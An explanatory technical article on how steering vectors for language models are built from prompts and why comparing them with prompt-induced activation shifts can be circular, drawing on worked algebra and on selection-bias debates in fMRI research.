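# Circularity in comparing steering vectors with the activation shifts that prompts cause

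## What steering vectors are and what each recipe subtracts

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a large language model's internal state while the model generates text, to make a behaviour such as flattery or answering in German more or less likely. The model's weights don't change. Prompting serves the same purpose by putting an instruction or a few worked examples in the input. A prompt also changes the model's internal state, so researchers can check whether the steering vector points in the same direction as that change.

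The comparison is partly circular because most steering vectors are themselves made from prompts. A researcher runs the model on text with an instruction or demonstration, runs it again on text without one (or with the opposite one), and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. Someone who then measures the shift that the instruction causes, and finds it parallel to the vector, has partly repeated the same subtraction. The amount of overlap depends on which text the researcher used, which condition they subtracted, and at which word they read the activations. Published recipes differ on all three, sometimes under the same name.

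### Activations, layers and readout positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) writes this as a running sum, in which each component adds its output to the vector it received. The value of the sum for one token at one layer is called the *activation*, or hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, an activation has 1,600 entries. Llama 2 7B, which much of the work below uses, has 32 layers and so 32 activations for each token.

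Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so an activation cannot depend on later tokens. The *readout position*, the token or tokens at which a researcher records activations, therefore determines what text can influence them. At the last token of the input, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer. Over the tokens of an answer, the activations also reflect the words the model has already produced.

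To steer, the researcher picks a layer, a vector v and a strength α, and replaces the activation h by

h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Every later layer also receives the addition, because the activation is a running sum.

Comparisons often use two measurements. The *cosine similarity* of u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The *projection* of an activation h onto v is their inner product divided by the length of v alone, which gives how far h extends along v. With v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the projection is 3. Doubling h leaves the cosine at 0.6 but raises the projection to 6, so the cosine doesn't measure how strongly a prompt moved the model. Two random directions in a 1,600-dimensional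 space typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in absolute value. That is too low a baseline for judging two vectors made from overlapping text, because almost any value looks large beside it.

### The shift that a prompt causes

Let x be a question and p an instruction. Write h(x) for the activation at some layer and token when the model processes the question alone, and h(p, x) for the activation at the same layer and token when the instruction is there as well. The *prompt-induced shift* is

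Δ(p, x) = h(p, x) − h(x).

The token has to occur in both runs. If the instruction comes before the question, every token of the question can have a shift. If it comes after, the shift appears only at tokens after the instruction, because later tokens can't affect the activations at earlier ones.

The same definition extends to an answer y, as h(p, x, y) − h(x, y), provided that y is identical in both runs. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) let the model write an answer under the instruction, feed it the same answer after the original prompt alone, and subtract the activations token by token. They also distinguish the total shift built up from the first layer to layer l, which the formula above gives, from the contribution of layer l alone.

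Many recipes subtract the opposite instruction and not the absence of one. For a promoting instruction p⁺ and a suppressing instruction p⁻, the algebra is short:

h(p⁺, x) − h(p⁻, x) = Δ(p⁺, x) − Δ(p⁻, x).

A vector of this kind is the difference between the activation shifts that two instructions cause, so any effect the instructions share, such as that of a longer input, cancels out.

### Pairs of phrases and pairs of answers

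*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, which needs only two short prompts. The method takes a pair such as "Love" and "Hate", pads both to the same number of tokens, runs each through the model and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. It then scales the result and adds it to the activations of a new prompt at a chosen position. The paper's running example subtracts a blank prompt from the word "weddings", and another version subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". None of these prompts contains a question, so the difference is h(p) − h(p′), measured on the tokens of the phrases themselves. Even the version with a blank prompt has no x whose activation an instruction could shift.

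Contrastive activation addition (CAA) replaced the single pair by hundreds. In the original form, by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end. One question tells the model that its makers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents; (A) is yes and (B) is no. The positive copy ends in the letter that matches the behaviour under study, here corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and the negative copy ends in the other. The vector is

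v = average over questions of [h(x, c⁺) − h(x, c⁻)],

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the two letters and the readout position is the letter itself. No instruction appears on either side. The two runs differ in a single token, and part of the difference is simply the difference between an A and a B, which averages out only if each letter is the matching one about equally often. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter, and that from about a third of the way up the layers they separated by behaviour as well. They also tried system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for and against the same behaviours, and those prompts had no part in making the vectors.

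That last fact does not hold for every vector called CAA. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built CAA vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction before the question, or five worked examples before the question. When the prompt included the answer, they read the activation at the answer. When it didn't, the positive and negative prompts contained the same question, so the contrast had to come from instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and they read the activation at the last token of the prompt. A vector built without the answer is a difference of two prompt-induced shifts in the strict sense, while one built with the answer and no instructions contains no such shift. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite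 different directions.

The position where activations are read and the position where the vector is added are also separate choices. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols in the CAA formula, but its main test uses the position just before the answer for both. Panickssery and colleagues read activations at the answer letter and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

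### Instructions, present and absent

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and controlling concepts inside a model. For what it calls functions, such as honesty, *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses two role-play templates followed by the same statement. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The procedure cuts the statement off after each token in turn and records the activation at the cut. Each subtraction therefore compares activations for the same words at the same position under opposite instructions.

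The recipe flips the sign of every second difference and then, instead of averaging them, takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The flip is needed because principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of its inputs, which would otherwise remove the direction that the pairs have in common. The inner product of this "reading vector" with a new activation serves as a score.

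*Representation Engineering* also describes two other constructions. For concepts such as truthfulness, both sides use the same template, which tells the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a text. Only the text changes, so the subtraction does not contrast two instructions. The "contrast vector" is computed separately for each input x at the time of use. The model processes x under both prompts, and the difference, Δ(p⁺, x) − Δ(p⁻, x), is used to steer it without averaging over inputs.

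The recipe closest to the definition of a prompt-induced shift came a year later. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus a demand for valid JSON, a machine-readable text format. They recorded the activation at the last token of each input and averaged the differences:

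v = average over requests of [h(p, x) − h(x)].

The vector v is the average of Δ(p, x) over the requests used to extract it. If a researcher compares v with the shift that the same instruction causes at the same token and layer, only the requests differ. For the format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues also used prompts to set the steering strength. They scaled v to unit length and, at each token, added just enough of it to raise the activation's projection onto v to its average value on inputs that contain the instruction.

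In the example, the instruction comes at the end of the request. Unless the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message) ends both inputs with the same token, their last tokens are different words, and some of the difference in activations at the readout position comes from those words.

### Demonstrations

A model can also pick up a task from worked examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. Three kinds of vector came out of research on it in 2023. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) accurately lists them together as concurrent work, but this grouping hides that they treat the baseline in completely different ways.

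Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors, which are built by subtracting activations between paired texts. For a behaviour such as detoxification, each pair holds a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite, and the vector summarises the differences in activation between the two. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) re-ran the method in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*. For word tasks, such as finding antonyms, they put both sides into a question-and-answer format, with the right answer on the positive side and a random string of one to five words on the negative side. They added the vector to the running sum at all layers and all token positions, whereas Panickssery and colleagues describe the original method as steering the attention activations. Despite the name, the subtraction compares good text with bad text, rather than a new question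 after demonstrations with the same question alone, so it has more in common with the original CAA than with a prompt-induced shift.

The recipe for a task vector has no explicit subtraction step, but using the vector is equivalent to adding a difference. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) follows the definition by Hendel and colleagues. It collects 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of one task and then a query, and averages the activations at the final equals sign. This average then replaces the activation at the equals sign in a prompt that has no examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same operation with an arrow in place of the equals sign. If h(p, x′) is the activation for a query x′ that follows examples p, and h(x) is the activation for a query x without examples, then replacing h(x) with the average of h(p, x′) is the same as adding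 the difference between that average and h(x). The model's own activation without examples therefore becomes the baseline when the vector is used.

Function vectors have no such hidden baseline. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention component. For each head they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate a task. To find out which heads matter, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, put one head's average output in place of its actual output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

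effect of a head = probability with the average put in − probability without it.

Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over tasks, kept the strongest heads (ten in the model GPT-J) and summed those heads' average outputs to get the function vector, which they added to the activation. They used prompts with shuffled answers only to choose the heads. Those prompts would also make a natural baseline to subtract, since they have the format of the task without its content. Without that subtraction, the vector retains whatever the chosen heads output in response to the format.

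### Persona vectors

Persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) represent character traits such as sycophancy or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the pipeline, which starts from a trait's name and a one-line description. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers under each kind of prompt, and takes the difference between the two averages. The final vector comes from the layer where steering works best.

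Later work has kept the skeleton and varied the settings:

- *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and keeps only answers to which a judge model gives at least 50 out of 100 both for the trait and for coherence. It takes the vector from a layer about halfway up the model.
- *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) filters whole pairs. The altruistic answer must score at least 50 and its counterpart below 50, and the vector comes from layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B.
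- Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, cross 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per persona. Their models had no training in following system prompts, so a description of a character named Alex takes the system prompt's place.
- *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, with five pairs of system prompts for each and 2,400 answers per side.
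- *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the recipe to 53 traits with 40 questions each.

In nearly all of this work, a language model writes the contrasting instructions, so their wording reflects how that model tends to write. *PERSONA* (2026) tested whether this matters by using a different model to write them, and the vectors still steered well.

The subtraction mixes two ingredients. Let y⁺ and y⁻ be the answers that the model gives under p⁺ and p⁻. Then

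h(p⁺, x, y⁺) − h(p⁻, x, y⁻) = [h(p⁺, x, y⁺) − h(p⁻, x, y⁺)] + [h(p⁻, x, y⁺) − h(p⁻, x, y⁻)].

The first bracket holds the answer fixed and changes the instruction, so it is a difference of prompt-induced shifts. The second holds the instruction fixed and changes the answer, much as CAA changes its answer letters. How much each bracket contributes to a given persona vector has to be measured, and it depends on whether the system prompt is still in the input when the researcher records the activations. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) keeps the system prompt in the input. It averages over only the answer's tokens, but the model processes them after the full system prompt and question, so attention can carry the instruction into every recorded activation. If the researchers had run the stored answers through the model without the system prompt, only a difference between texts would remain.

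The choice of readout position can also remove the mixture. *Persona Matters* uses the average over answers in its experiments, but it also computes a version at the last token of the prompt. There is no answer yet at that token, so the vector reduces to h(p⁺, x) − h(p⁻, x).

The related recipe in *The Assistant Axis* reverses the usual order of subtraction. Its axis is the average activation over the model's default answers minus the average over answers in which system prompts have it play other characters. In Lambert's notation, v = h(assistant) − h(roles). The axis is therefore roughly the negative of the average shift that role instructions cause, but it also reflects differences between the answers themselves.

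### Vectors fitted to prompts, and prompts fitted to vectors

The recipes so far take a difference and hope that it does what the prompt did. Prompt steering replacement, the method of Heyman and Vandeputte, makes the imitation explicit. Their starting point was a measurement: a prompt shifts some tokens of an answer strongly and others hardly at all, while ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the token. With h as the unsteered activation, the replacement is

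h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z,

where z is the steering vector and w and b are further parameters. Training adjusts all three so that the steered activations match, in squared error, those that the model has under the prompt. A second version of the training gives up on matching activations and only makes the prompted answer likely. In the first version, closeness to the prompt-induced shift is the quantity that the training optimises. Finding it afterwards on the same kind of material shows that the training worked and little else.

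Prefix steering, as described in *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), does not fit a new vector. It adds existing directions, including ordinary differences of means, only over a short span that starts at the final token of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu connect this to prompting in their theory. They consider one attention head, hold all other activations fixed, and ask when adding a vector r to the last input token's activation has the same effect on the head's output as appending one extra prompt token. An exact match exists under a mild condition, which follows from the softmax formula for attention. Let a be the head's unnormalised weight on the input token and b its weight on the extra token. After r is added, the input token must have the combined weight a + b and the weighted average of the two tokens' contents. Moving its activation a fraction b/(a + b) of the way towards the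 extra token's activation gives the right content. Getting the right weight takes a further component that changes the weight without changing the content, and the condition is that such a component exists.

The extra token comes after the input token, so the prompt-induced shift at the input token is exactly zero, while the displacement r there is generally not zero. A vector can therefore reproduce a prompt's effect on a head's output without resembling any shift that the prompt causes where the vector is added.

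Akar fits a prompt to a vector, rather than a vector to a prompt. For German, the vector at each of four layers is the mean activation on German question-and-answer texts minus the mean on their English counterparts, taken at the second-to-last token. Akar adds this vector to the activations at a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the answer, and stores the result as a target. A search then looks for a string to append to the request that brings the activations at those fixed tokens as close as possible to the target. At each step, the search uses gradients to list promising replacements for tokens in the string, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The resulting string does make models answer in German. But because the search optimizes the string to produce a shift equal to αv, a high cosine between that shift and αv shows that the search met its own objective.

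Prompts can also be generated automatically before the subtraction. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) does this to build vectors that move a model from one word to another, such as from "bank" to "treasury". Each prompt lists clues. Some clues fit both words (money, finance) and appear in both prompts, while others fit only one (a teller for the bank, bonds for the treasury). The subtraction cancels the shared clues and is supposed to leave the distinguishing ones. The prompts contain no behavioural instruction, but the procedure that generates them gives them regularities of its own. If a comparison draws its test prompts from the same procedure, those prompts will have the same regularities.

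### The recipes side by side

The reference shift in the table is h(p, x) − h(x) for a behavioural instruction p, read at the last token of the input. "Same instruction" means that the recipe can contain the instruction whose shift is later measured. The rows are ordered roughly from most overlap to least. Prefix steering has no row because it has the same overlap as whichever direction it uses.

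| Recipe | What comes off what | Same instruction? | Same baseline (no instruction)? | Same readout position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction vectors | Request alone, from request with instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt steering replacement, activation-matching version | Fitted to: answer without instruction, from same answer with it | Yes | Yes | Only if the shift is read on answer tokens |
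| Search for a suffix that matches a vector | Fitted until the suffix's shift equals the vector | The suffix takes the instruction's place | Yes | Yes, at the fixed tokens before the answer |
| CAA with instructions and no answer in place; persona vectors at the last prompt token | Suppressing instruction, from promoting instruction | Yes | No, opposite instruction | Yes |
| Honest/dishonest templates; contrast vectors | Same text under the opposite instruction | Yes | No, opposite instruction | No, tokens of the statement or answer |
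| Persona vectors, average over answers | Answers under suppressing prompts, from answers under promoting prompts | Yes | No, opposite instruction | No, answer tokens, and the answers differ |
| Task vectors | Nothing at extraction; the model's own activation at replacement | No, demonstrations | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| Function vectors | Nothing | No, demonstrations | No | Last token, but outputs of selected heads |
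| Concept templates | One text, from another under the same template | No | No | Yes |
| Activation addition | Second phrase or a blank, from first phrase | Only if the phrase is the instruction | Only with a blank | No, tokens of the phrases |
| In-context vectors | Undesired text, from desired text | No | No | No |
| CAA, original form | Other answer letter, from matching letter | No | No | No, answer letter |

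## Why agreement can follow from the construction

The top row of the table shows the extreme case. An instruction vector is the average of h(p, x) − h(x) over a set of requests. If a researcher measures the shift that the same instruction causes and averages it over the same requests, the result is the same vector, so the cosine between the two is 1. This would be true even for a network with random weights or a model that never obeys the instruction, as long as the extra tokens change its activations at all.

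A milder version compares the average with the individual differences that went into it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the mean cosine between a steering vector and each of its activation differences to measure how well one vector represents them all. That is a fair description of the data at hand. As a forecast for new inputs it is too high, because each difference makes up 1/n of the average. If n differences are equally long and orthogonal, they have nothing in common, yet each has a cosine of 1/√n with their average. That is 0.45 for five pairs and 0.1 for a hundred. If the differences have an average cosine of r with one another, the figures are

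- for a difference inside the average: √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)
- for a new one of the same kind: r divided by that square root.

With r = 0.1 and five pairs, these are 0.53 and 0.19. With a hundred pairs they are 0.33 and 0.30, so this kind of overlap matters mainly for vectors made from a few pairs.

Switching to another extraction formula doesn't remove the circularity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares CAA vectors with directions from logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates two sets of activations. The two methods gave similar directions in three of the four cases, with mean cosines across layers between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in both models tested and for honesty in Llama. For honesty in Qwen, the mean cosine was only 0.80. But both methods summarise the same contrast between aligned and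 misaligned text, so their agreement can't show that the contrast isolates the trait.

### An additive model with invented numbers

Most comparisons overlap only in part. The questions may be new while the instruction stays the same, or the instruction may be a paraphrase. How much agreement the remaining overlap guarantees depends on what a prompt-induced shift consists of. A simple model treats it as a sum of four parts:

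Δ(p, x) = t + g + w + e.

The *trait part* t is common to all ways of eliciting one behaviour and specific to that behaviour. The *general instruction part* g is the part of the shift that almost any added instruction would cause, for instance by making the input longer. The *wording part* w is specific to one phrasing. The last term, e, is sampling noise, which differs from question to question.

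Assume that all the parts are orthogonal, and that different traits and different wordings have orthogonal parts of their own. Squared lengths then add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem, and the inner product of two shifts is the total squared length of the parts that they share. For two shifts of equal length,

cosine = squared length of the shared parts / squared length of one whole shift.

As an example, we can give the trait part a squared length of 1, the general instruction part 2 and the wording part 3, and ignore the noise. These numbers are invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

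| The vector compared with the shift from | Shared parts | Cosine | Cosine if no shift had a trait part |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same wording on new questions | t, g, w | 6/6 = 1.0 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| another wording for the same trait | t, g | 3/6 = 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| an instruction for an unrelated trait | g | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The first comparison gives perfect agreement even though the trait accounts for only one sixth of the squared length, and the last column shows that it would do so with no trait part at all. New questions are therefore a weak test on their own, and new wordings are a stronger one. The 0.5 in the second row also means little unless it is compared with the 0.33 in the third row. The difference between them is 1/6, the trait's share of the squared length.

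Averaging over more questions moves the cosine towards 1, while the trait's share of the stable part stays at one sixth. If the noise on a single question has a squared length of 12, comparing one question's shift with another's under the same wording gives a cosine of 6/(6 + 12) = 0.33. If both sides average over 20 questions, the noise falls to 12/20 = 0.6 and the cosine rises to 6/6.6 = 0.91. With 200 questions, the cosine is 0.99.

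Real shifts won't fit the model exactly. Two paraphrases that both contain the word "honest" probably share some of their wording part, which would raise the figure in the second row for a reason unrelated to honest behaviour. An instruction may also affect some questions more than others. The model is still useful for keeping track of the parts of a shift, and a researcher can estimate those parts from real activations by varying wording and trait separately.

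A similar problem arises in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers correlate these patterns to judge which stimuli the brain represents alike. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each pattern's mean from its values. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, modelled each measured pattern as a sum of components plus noise. They simulated three stimuli whose patterns had true pairwise correlations of 0, −0.2 and 0.8. They then added to every trial a common pattern with four times the variance of the stimulus patterns, such as a cue before each stimulus might produce. All the correlations became strongly positive. Without noise, the pair with a true correlation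 of −0.2 would have a measured correlation of (4 − 0.2)/5 = 0.76, so two slightly opposed patterns would look very similar.

Diedrichsen and colleagues also note that, without a control condition, a high correlation can come from similar stimuli or from a large common component, and we can't determine which from the data. They therefore assume that certain pairs are uncorrelated and measure the others against them. The unrelated trait in the table provides this baseline, which is valid only to the extent that the trait really is unrelated.

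### The shared baseline

In the same simulation, Diedrichsen and colleagues tried to remove the common component by recording a control condition and subtracting it from every pattern. The correlations moved closer to the truth but stayed too high, and the error grew with the noise. The measured control pattern contained random error of its own, and the subtraction put the same error into every pattern.

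Three numbers are enough to show the effect. Let a, b and c vary independently with the same variance σ², so that a and c have a correlation of 0. Subtracting b from both gives

covariance of (a − b) and (c − b) = variance of b = σ²,

variance of (a − b) = variance of (c − b) = 2σ²,

and hence a correlation of σ²/2σ² = 0.5. With unequal variances the general formula is

Var(b) / √[(Var(a) + Var(b)) · (Var(c) + Var(b))].

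If the variance of b is four times that of each of the other two, the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. If it is a quarter of theirs, the correlation is 0.2.

Karl Pearson described the same effect for division in 1897 and named it spurious correlation. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the correlation, which is about 0.5 for two ratios with a common denominator if all three quantities are independent and have the same relative variation. For example, if someone grouped bone measurements in threes at random and divided two in each group by the third, the two ratios would show such a correlation. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which is why 0.5 appears in both cases.

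The effect still appears in current biology. In *When normalization induces correlation*, Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026) took gene-activity measurements from human airway cells, picked a gene at random, and subtracted its values from those of 1,000 others. The average correlation between genes was between 0.01 and 0.20 before the subtraction, depending on how they had prepared the data, and between 0.58 and 0.72 afterwards. Rank-based correlation measures did not prevent the effect in their simulations, and larger samples only made the false value more precise. *A Pleiotropy-Informed Bayesian False Discovery Rate Adapted to a Shared Control Design* describes a version in genetics that is closer to the steering case. When two studies of different diseases use the same healthy control subjects, their estimated effects become positively correlated.

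For steering vectors, a and c are the average activations under two instructions, and b is the average without any instruction. Unlike repeated brain scans or gene counts, repeated runs of a model on the same text produce the same activations, apart from rounding. The random error therefore comes from the choice of questions and, where the model writes answers, from the sampling of those answers.

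Suppose each of the three averages uses its own 20 questions, and the activation for a single question differs from the overall mean by a vector of squared length 40. Each average then has an error of squared length 2. Let the two instructions cause true shifts that are orthogonal and have squared length 1. Both estimated shifts include the baseline's error, so their cosine is 2/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. With 200 questions per average, it falls to 0.2/1.4 = 0.14. More data helps here, unlike in the simulations by Fukutani and colleagues, because it shrinks the error but not the true shifts. If neither instruction has any effect, the estimated shifts contain only error, and the expected cosine stays near 0.5 for any number of questions.

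Pairing activations by question removes the problem in the simplest case. Without an instruction, the activation for question x is h(x) = m + q(x), where m is the mean activation over all questions and q(x) is this question's deviation from it. If an instruction p adds the same shift s to every question's activation, then h(p, x) = m + q(x) + s. Subtracting h(x) cancels q(x) before any averaging and leaves only s.

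The question terms q(x) cancel only partly if the instruction also weakens the trace of the question, as it might when the readout position is a token of the instruction. With h(p, x) = m + (1 − k)q(x) + s, the difference from the baseline is s − kq(x), so two shifts measured on the same questions share the average of −kq(x). Measuring them on different questions, each still paired with its own baseline, removes this shared term as well.

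Answers written by the model are harder to pair. For persona vectors averaged over answers, two runs on the same question produce different texts. If two vectors are computed by subtracting the same stored baseline answers, they also share any accidental features of those answers. A quality filter that drops answers from only one side breaks the pairing too, because the two averages then cover different questions.

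Pairing doesn't affect the general instruction part, which is the real difference between having an instruction and having none. This part is in every paired difference and doesn't shrink with more questions. Only another baseline can cancel it, and other baselines have side effects. Many fMRI researchers subtract the mean over all conditions, a practice that Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) examined in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*. Algebraically, if k unrelated patterns have equal variance, subtracting their mean from each makes every pair correlate at −1/(k − 1).

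Comparing a change with its own baseline can also produce a negative correlation. A researcher might ask whether an instruction moves activations most on questions where the projection onto the steering vector was low without it. This means correlating x with y − x, where x is the projection without the instruction and y is the projection with it. If x and y are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is −0.71. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* discusses this problem, called mathematical coupling, for brain stimulation. Grouping the cases by their baseline doesn't avoid it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons grouped by their activity before a treatment, where the less active neurons seem to become more active afterwards and the more active ones less so.

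### Agreement produced by selection

Choosing a favourable result is a separate problem that can create agreement even between two vectors that share no text, instruction or baseline. For example, a researcher might compute the cosine at all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and report the highest. If the 32 values scattered independently around one true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would be about 0.2 above it on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real excess is probably smaller.

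Choosing features can inflate agreement far more. Two random vectors with normally distributed entries have a cosine near 0, but if we keep only the entries where their signs match, about half of them, the cosine rises to about 2/π, or 0.64. Dropping example pairs because their differences point away from the steering vector has a similar effect.

In 2009 two papers made such practices a public controversy in brain imaging. In one of them, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. They distinguish complete circularity, where the data no longer affect the outcome, from the more common case where the data still affect the outcome but the assumptions distort it. The cosine of 1 between a vector and itself is completely circular, while the 0.5 in the additive model is a distorted measurement,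 because it depends on the trait part but not only on that part.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' main demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half and tried to predict the kind of object and the task from the brain pattern. Accuracy was above 90% for both, where guessing would give 50%. They repeated the procedure on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

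Splitting the data into halves gave no protection because the selection came before the split. A researcher who picks a layer using all the questions and then reports the cosine on "held-out" ones has the same problem. Selection is harmless if its criterion is independent of the reported number under the null hypothesis of no true effect. Choosing the layer where steering works best, as persona-vector recipes do, may or may not meet that condition when the reported number is a cosine with the prompt's shift. A researcher would have to show that it does, or choose the layer on other data.

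Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, and found at least one non-independent selective analysis in 42% of them. They didn't conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the claims didn't always depend on the distorted result and the distortion may often have been small.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned the correlations reported between personality questionnaire scores and fMRI signals. Both measures are unreliable enough that, by their estimate, even a perfect underlying relation should give an observed correlation of no more than about 0.74, yet many papers reported higher ones. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their figures, and 53 gave details. In 28 cases,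 the researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues call this the nonindependence error. In the brain-imaging debate, the term therefore refers to selection, not to the shared text or baseline of the earlier examples.

To show how strong the effect can be, they searched 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange for ones that had correlated with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska over ten trading days. The securities they kept had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature. For brain data, they propose selecting voxels using one half of the scans and measuring the correlation on the other half.

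Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, objected that the examples made of pure noise were irrelevant, because if a study corrects its threshold for the number of voxels it tests, the voxels that pass mostly or entirely reflect real effects. They thought Vul and colleagues had confused finding where an effect exists with estimating how large it is. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, also defended the whole-brain search as a valid procedure with a single step of inference. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"*, considered the problem an ordinary case of selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI.

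Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* that nobody had disputed their central claim that the reported correlations were too high. They also quoted papers that had treated the size of those correlations as a finding. One had compared the 74% of variance explained by a selected brain region with the 16% explained by a questionnaire. In the only reanalysis they knew of that used an unbiased method, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, which reduced the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

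Nichols and Poline's defence is sound for brain maps, where detecting a nonzero correlation is a result, but it doesn't carry over well to steering vectors. A corrected threshold guards against chance agreement, whereas two vectors that share an instruction's wording agree for a reason other than chance. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a relevant distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of existing knowledge. Selecting the best layer exploits noise, which a test on fresh data will reveal. But the resemblance between an instruction's vector and the instruction's effect was already known from how the vector was built, so it will appear again with every new set of questions.

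### What circularity leaves open

A steering vector can still capture something real when its construction guarantees the agreement. An instruction vector with a guaranteed cosine of 1 may be what makes a model write valid JSON, and the trait part in the invented example is real even though it is small. But the agreement isn't evidence for either, because it would be equally high for a vector that contained only wording and had no effect on behaviour.

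It isn't a mistake to compare differences. After the derivation of the bone result, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that a correlation between ratios isn't necessarily misleading. Whether it misleads depends on whether the causes under study act on the ratios or on the separate measurements. Steering adds a vector to an activation, so the change in the activation is a sensible quantity to compare. But the construction changes the value to expect when the trait contributes nothing, which was 0.4 rather than zero in the invented example.

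A low cosine doesn't prove failure either. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering vectors trained by different methods for the same behaviour. Methods that steer at all layers at once produced vectors with low cosines to one another, even at layers where the steered activations stayed close to those under the prompt. Different sets of additions can evidently lead to nearly the same activations, so the vector at one layer need not reflect what the prompt does there. They recommend studying a prompt's effect at a particular layer by leaving the prompt in place and replacing only its contribution at that layer.

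## Holding out questions and instruction wordings

Measuring the prompt-induced shift on new questions keeps it from sharing sampling noise with the steering vector, but both still include the effect of the instruction's wording. To find out how much of their agreement comes from that wording, a researcher also has to hold out some wordings.

### What new questions and new wordings each remove

Many recipes average over several phrasings of an instruction, and the standard persona-vector recipe uses five. In the additive example, the trait, general instruction and wording parts had squared lengths of 1, 2 and 3. Averaging over five wordings leaves the first two parts intact and shrinks the wording part to 3/5 = 0.6, so the vector has a squared length of 3.6. Ignoring noise, its cosine is

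- with the shift from one of the five wordings: 3.6/√(3.6 · 6) = 0.775
- with the shift from a sixth wording: 3/√(3.6 · 6) = 0.645.

The first figure is higher only because the tested wording contributed a fifth of the vector. With 20 wordings, the two figures would be 0.72 and 0.69. Even the lower figure doesn't measure the trait alone, since an instruction for an unrelated trait would still reach 0.43 because of the general instruction part.

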